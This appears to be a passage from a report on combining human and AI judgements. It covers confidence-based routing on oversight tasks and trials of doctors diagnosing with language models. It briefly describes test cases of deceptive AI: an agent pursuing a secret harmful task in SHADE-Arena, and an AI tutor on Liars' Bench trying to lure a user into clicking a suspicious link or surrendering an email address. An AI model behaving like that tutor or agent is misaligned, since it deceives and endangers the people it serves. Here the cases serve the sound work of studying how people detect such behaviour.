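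Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. In SHADE-Arena, the label appears to record whether the agent succeeded at a secret harmful task, not whether it behaved suspiciously. People who correctly noticed a failed attempt would have been marked wrong.

### Why confidence did not identify the useful corrections

The researchers then tried several rules for choosing between the people's answer and the model's on each item. They measured the model's confidence in several ways, including its own estimate and the agreement among five answers. Some rules chose the more confident party's answer, some chose the people's answer whenever the model's confidence was low, and others used both confidence scores to predict how likely each party was to be right.

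Routing questions between people and a model scored an average of 0.3 points below whichever of the two was better, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pair of people and model. It did so even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

This comparison is demanding because the better party changes from one dataset to another. For example, Gemini was best on FACTS, and people were best on the household tasks. Routing each item to the more confident of Sonnet and the unassisted people scored 67.9% across all the test items, a small but statistically significant gain of 0.9 points over using Sonnet for everything. A perfect routing rule would have gained 12.1 points over Sonnet.

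Better calibration did not help, because calibration does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. The standard adjustments mostly stretch or compress the scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one usually still does. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, so both were useful but imperfect signs of error. Agreement among the three people had a lower AUROC, 0.64.

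Sonnet's low confidence was a reason to ask people about CulturalBench questions but not about the reasoning puzzles. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers to a CulturalBench question agreed, people were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet in 17. Under the same condition on the puzzles, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general version of this. They consider yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that sees only the parties' calibrated probabilities. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than even the less accurate one. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

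| Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Questions | Person right | Model right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 60% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The person and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Each is right on 40 of the 50 questions they answer with 80% confidence and on 30 of the 50 they answer with 60% confidence. But whenever their confidence differs, the more confident one is wrong. Following the more confident one gives 60% accuracy, compared with 70% for either alone.

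The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, following it is always safe, so one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Otherwise, a developer needs records of how often each party is right when the two disagree. Methods for learning to defer use such records, but the versions that Shi and colleagues trained on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not consistently beat the better party either. One of them sent 95.8% of the questions to people.

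### When the model is far ahead

People and models were almost equally accurate on the eight tasks, which is a favourable case for combining them. By contrast, in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was 68.9% accurate and the raters were 49.9% accurate. Only the raters were right on 85 of the 952 questions, and only the model was right on 266. A rule that replaced the model's answer with the raters' on randomly chosen disagreements would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained.

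The best rule's gain of 0.4 points was less than a twentieth of what a perfect rule would have added, and could easily be due to chance. The rule sent people only nine of the 85 questions on which they could have corrected the model. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 70%, too high to trigger a review. The best possible confidence threshold, chosen with the answers known, would have added only 0.6 points.

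Xu and colleagues also tested earlier versions of the two kinds of help, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the change was not significant. So this help did not reduce useful corrections, although it appeared to in the later study. One possible reason is that the model could search the web while helping, which may have made its second suggestion more useful. People still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong.

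People answered nine of the 17 deception questions correctly without help, but the final answers were wrong on all 17 when the model divided the questions into subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link. The model wrote ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later had the model state the purpose of the whole task and explain how each subtask served it. The failure did not recur, and people scored 48.0% on the Liars' Bench test items with subtasks and 46.9% without.

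The earlier study also suggested a way to route questions without using confidence. People had detected an AI tutor's attempt to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model had detected suspicious links. People also did well on facts that they could find with a single search. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules and had GPT-5.4 mini read each new question and decide whether people or a model should answer it. Compared with using GPT-5.4 mini's own answers throughout, the rules scored 4.6 points higher on Liars' Bench, 6.9 points lower on CulturalBench, and 1.1 points lower on average across the eight datasets. The average loss could be chance, but patterns from one set of tasks did not apply reliably to another. A developer would need correct answers for a sample of the disagreements on their own task to find out whether people or the model are right more often.

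## Doctors and language models in diagnosis

Unlike the raters on the eight oversight tasks, doctors have years of training in the questions they answer. They usually write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms with the most likely first, rather than choose between two labels. Researchers have combined doctors with language models in two main ways. Some pool diagnoses that the doctor and the model made separately. Others show the doctor the model's answer and let the doctor decide.

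### Pooling separate diagnoses

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested pooling on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases and then see a vetted solution. Doctors had submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses. About 37% of the doctors were senior and most of the rest were residents, who are still in training, but the two groups did about equally well. The researchers gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

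Before counting votes, software matched different names for the same diagnosis, such as "HIV disease" and "HIV infection". It standardised spelling and abbreviations, then looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms that gives synonyms for a condition the same ID. It found one for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it picked the entry closest in meaning. On diagnoses that had an exact match, this fallback chose the same ID 99.4% of the time, but it probably makes more mistakes on the unusual wordings it was meant for.

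A diagnosis then scores 1 point for each list that puts it first, 1/2 for each that puts it second, and so on. If $r_j(d)$ is the position of diagnosis $d$ on member $j$'s list and $w_j$ is that member's weight, the total is

$$S(d)=\sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}$$

and members who did not list the diagnosis add nothing. The diagnoses with the highest totals form the group's list.

The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each member of a group started with a weight of 1 and gained weight for each correct answer that others missed. In a group of four, a member who alone got a case right gained 0.75, while nobody gained anything if all four were right. Each model had its own weight, but the doctors shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

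The published figures for how often each party missed the correct diagnosis give these results:

| Source of the list | Correct diagnosis among the top five |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 51% |
| One model | 46–66% |
| Five doctors pooled | 78% |
| Oracle choosing between one doctor and the best model | about 76% |
| Oracle choosing between five pooled doctors and the best model | about 85% |

Comparing one doctor with one model favours the model, because models always listed five diagnoses and doctors could stop at one. The best model missed the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases. A single doctor had listed it in about 30% of those, which puts the oracle figure for the pair 10 points above the model's 66%.

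Actual pooling achieved some of that gain. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Mixed groups generally beat individual doctors and models even when every member's answers had equal weight, so a hospital without records of past accuracy could still benefit.

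### A diagnosis that every model missed

An invented case shows how a doctor can rescue a diagnosis. A patient has a fever, a headache and a dry cough, and the correct diagnosis is psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds. Three models each list three conditions, and none of them lists psittacosis:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Bacterial pneumonia | Influenza | Legionnaires' disease |
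| Model B | Bacterial pneumonia | Covid-19 | Influenza |
| Model C | Legionnaires' disease | Bacterial pneumonia | Tuberculosis |

With equal weights, bacterial pneumonia scores 2.5, Legionnaires' disease 1.33 and influenza 0.83. If one doctor answers only "psittacosis", it scores 1 and enters the group's list in third place. Third place is enough if another doctor will use the list as a reminder of what to test for. If a second doctor independently gives the same answer, psittacosis rises to second place, and if a third does too, it rises to first.

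Correcting a wrong answer is harder when the models share it, as they do here with pneumonia. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same condition first. As with the 698 advertising categories, there were many different wrong answers they could give.

The models date from 2024 or earlier. The platform's editors may also have favoured educational cases over the very common ones doctors see every day, so the researchers regard the gains they measured as an upper bound for ordinary practice.

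### A second doctor only when needed

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a cheaper method than having five doctors diagnose every patient. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is accepted. If not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, four of them medical. The AI systems included image classifiers and other specialised programs, so the results may not carry over exactly to language models. On all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than one person shown the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5 points.

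Most of the difference comes from how each method settles disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Person seeing the advice ends up right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. In 1,000 cases, they would get about 175 of the disagreements right, compared with about 210 for the tiebreaker. The tree does worse than people when the advice is bad, but good advice was more common.

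The tree also uses more people than the advice method, which always used one. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues did not test whether two people who had both seen the advice would have done as well as the tree. They suggest having senior doctors break the ties, so that they see only the disputed cases.

### Trials of doctors using a model

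Most trials have let doctors consult a model instead of pooling their answers with the model's. An early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. Doctors who had it scored 2 points higher than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The model alone scored far higher than either group, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out.

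Later trials changed how the model presented its advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors work through up to six cases in an hour with a customised GPT-4. The model pointed out where its assessment differed from the doctor's and criticised both. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses for difficult kidney cases, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

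| Trial | What doctors without the model had | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Conventional reference sources | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Conventional reference sources | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | No other sources provided | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two trials used the same cases and marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, but one reports medians and the other reports means. The kidney trial measured how often the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one. Its control group had no alternative source of information, which probably made the model's benefit look larger than it would in a hospital.

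Everett and colleagues may also have underestimated doctors' unaided performance, because they had no separate control group. Their 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who knew they would see the model's opinion next, and such doctors may not try as hard. In the kidney trial, the AI group was right 25.4% of the time before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the control group. The gap could be due to chance or to doctors saving effort for their second attempt. The estimated gain from using GPT-5 is 32 points if the AI group is compared with its own first answers, but 20 if it is compared with the control group. The problem may be small in Everett and colleagues' trial, because their doctors' first answers scored about the same as the control group in the earlier trial.

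Training may increase the benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using language models. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the doctors scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that, across all such trials, doctors with a model do better on average than doctors without one, but warns that many studies have a high risk of bias and that disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

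### Planting wrong recommendations

Researchers rarely see how doctors respond to a model's errors when the model is usually right. Some researchers have therefore inserted errors on purpose to measure *automation bias*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s term for over-reliance on automated output.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

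The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole difference, the average loss on them was about 28 points.

However, the control group received error-free advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help from good advice rather than harm from flawed advice. A third group with no model would have shown whether flawed advice was worse than none.

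Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. This study also compared good advice with bad advice, so the falls again overstate the harm of bad advice relative to no advice.

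One way to reduce the problem is to have other models check the recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The traffic light would also fail to warn doctors when the other models made the same mistake, which is probably less likely with planted errors than with a model's own errors.

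### Why the order matters

When a doctor commits to an answer before seeing the model's, agreement between them is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 85%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 67.5% of the questions and be right on about 94% of those. The other 32.5% are worth reviewing. If the doctor instead sees the model's answer first and simply accepts it, they will agree every time and be right 85% of the time, with no disagreements to show which answers are doubtful.

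Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the model's opinion from the start and 43 to give their own answers first. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). But the first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

That result is not very surprising, because the model alone scored higher than the doctors, and anything that moves them towards its answers will tend to raise their scores. Seeing the model's answer first would be more dangerous if the model were wrong more often. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found that people did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when a case was passed between them and the AI.

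The doctor's answer can also influence the model's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case by itself before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where the model answered first, the figure was 3%. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe the risk in the title of a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. A hospital can avoid it by sending the model only the case, then adding the doctor's answer after the model has given its own.

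Doctors who give their own answer before seeing a model's advice do not always use that advice well. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the correct diagnosis 178 times when the doctor's first answer was wrong, and doctors adopted it only 85 times. Only one of 69 correct first answers became incorrect, but this is weak evidence that wrong advice does little harm. Those 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those that GPT-5 agreed with, so the trial included few cases in which wrong advice could have misled a doctor.

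Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also gave their own estimates first, judging whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. Twenty-nine switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent. Answering first therefore helps partly by recording the doctor's original answer, so that someone can still pool it or send the disagreement to another doctor.

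Cases took slightly longer when the doctor went first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the model did, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the doctor-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant. In the kidney trial, seeing the suggestions did not significantly change how long participants took, but *AI Consilium* describes a trial on treatment decisions in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher and took longer.

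### When the model is more accurate than the doctor

In all three trials in the table, the model alone scored higher than doctors who used it, although the difference in Everett and colleagues' trial was not significant. This fits the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues, where people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people working alone. Closing the gap would require doctors to accept more of the model's correct suggestions without accepting more of its mistakes.

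Pooling has a limit too. On yes-or-no questions, Berger and colleagues' tree amounts to a three-way majority vote, so two doctors can outvote a more accurate model. If errors are independent and each doctor is right with probability $p_H$, the tree beats the model alone only while the model's accuracy is below

$$\frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2+(1-p_H)^2}$$

For doctors who are right 75% of the time, the limit is 90%, as it was for two weaker models with that accuracy:

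| Model's accuracy | Model's errors corrected, per 1,000 cases | Correct answers overruled, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 113 | 50 | 86% |
| 90% | 56 | 56 | 90% |
| 95% | 28 | 59 | 92% |

The limit should be higher for open-ended diagnosis, because two doctors who are both wrong will often name different conditions, and a sensible rule would then keep the model's answer. If the doctors' errors overlap with the model's, the second doctor will correct fewer mistakes, which lowers the limit.

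Cases could also be divided between AI and doctors. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies how radiologists work with AI, proposed that AI read the cases on which it is confident and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report says that his proposal followed a study of 227 radiologists whose average accuracy did not improve with AI help, because they gave its output too little weight. The proposal uses the same kind of routing as the DeepMind experiment and would also leave uncorrected any errors the AI made with confidence.

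### From written cases to clinics

Much of the work of diagnosis is done before a case is written up. Someone has already asked the right questions, examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. The model's score on such a case therefore doesn't show how well it would diagnose a patient who forgets to mention an important detail.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three diagnoses in 65% of 120 consultations without AI help and 75% of 140 with it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2.7 to 22.6.

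*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real patients in this group of studies. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers a language model that read their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. The other 51 used the same records system without it.

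Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit for patients, and its results make a large benefit unlikely.

The model did improve the written record. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes, with odds about 70% higher for each. The better notes may reflect better care, or the model may have prompted officers to write down more of what they were already doing.

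Ignored advice may be one reason patients did not clearly benefit. The experts also examined 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4%.

The system cost about four US cents per patient to run, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Measuring its effect on health would cost much more, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and deaths and hospital admissions are rare. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in those outcomes.
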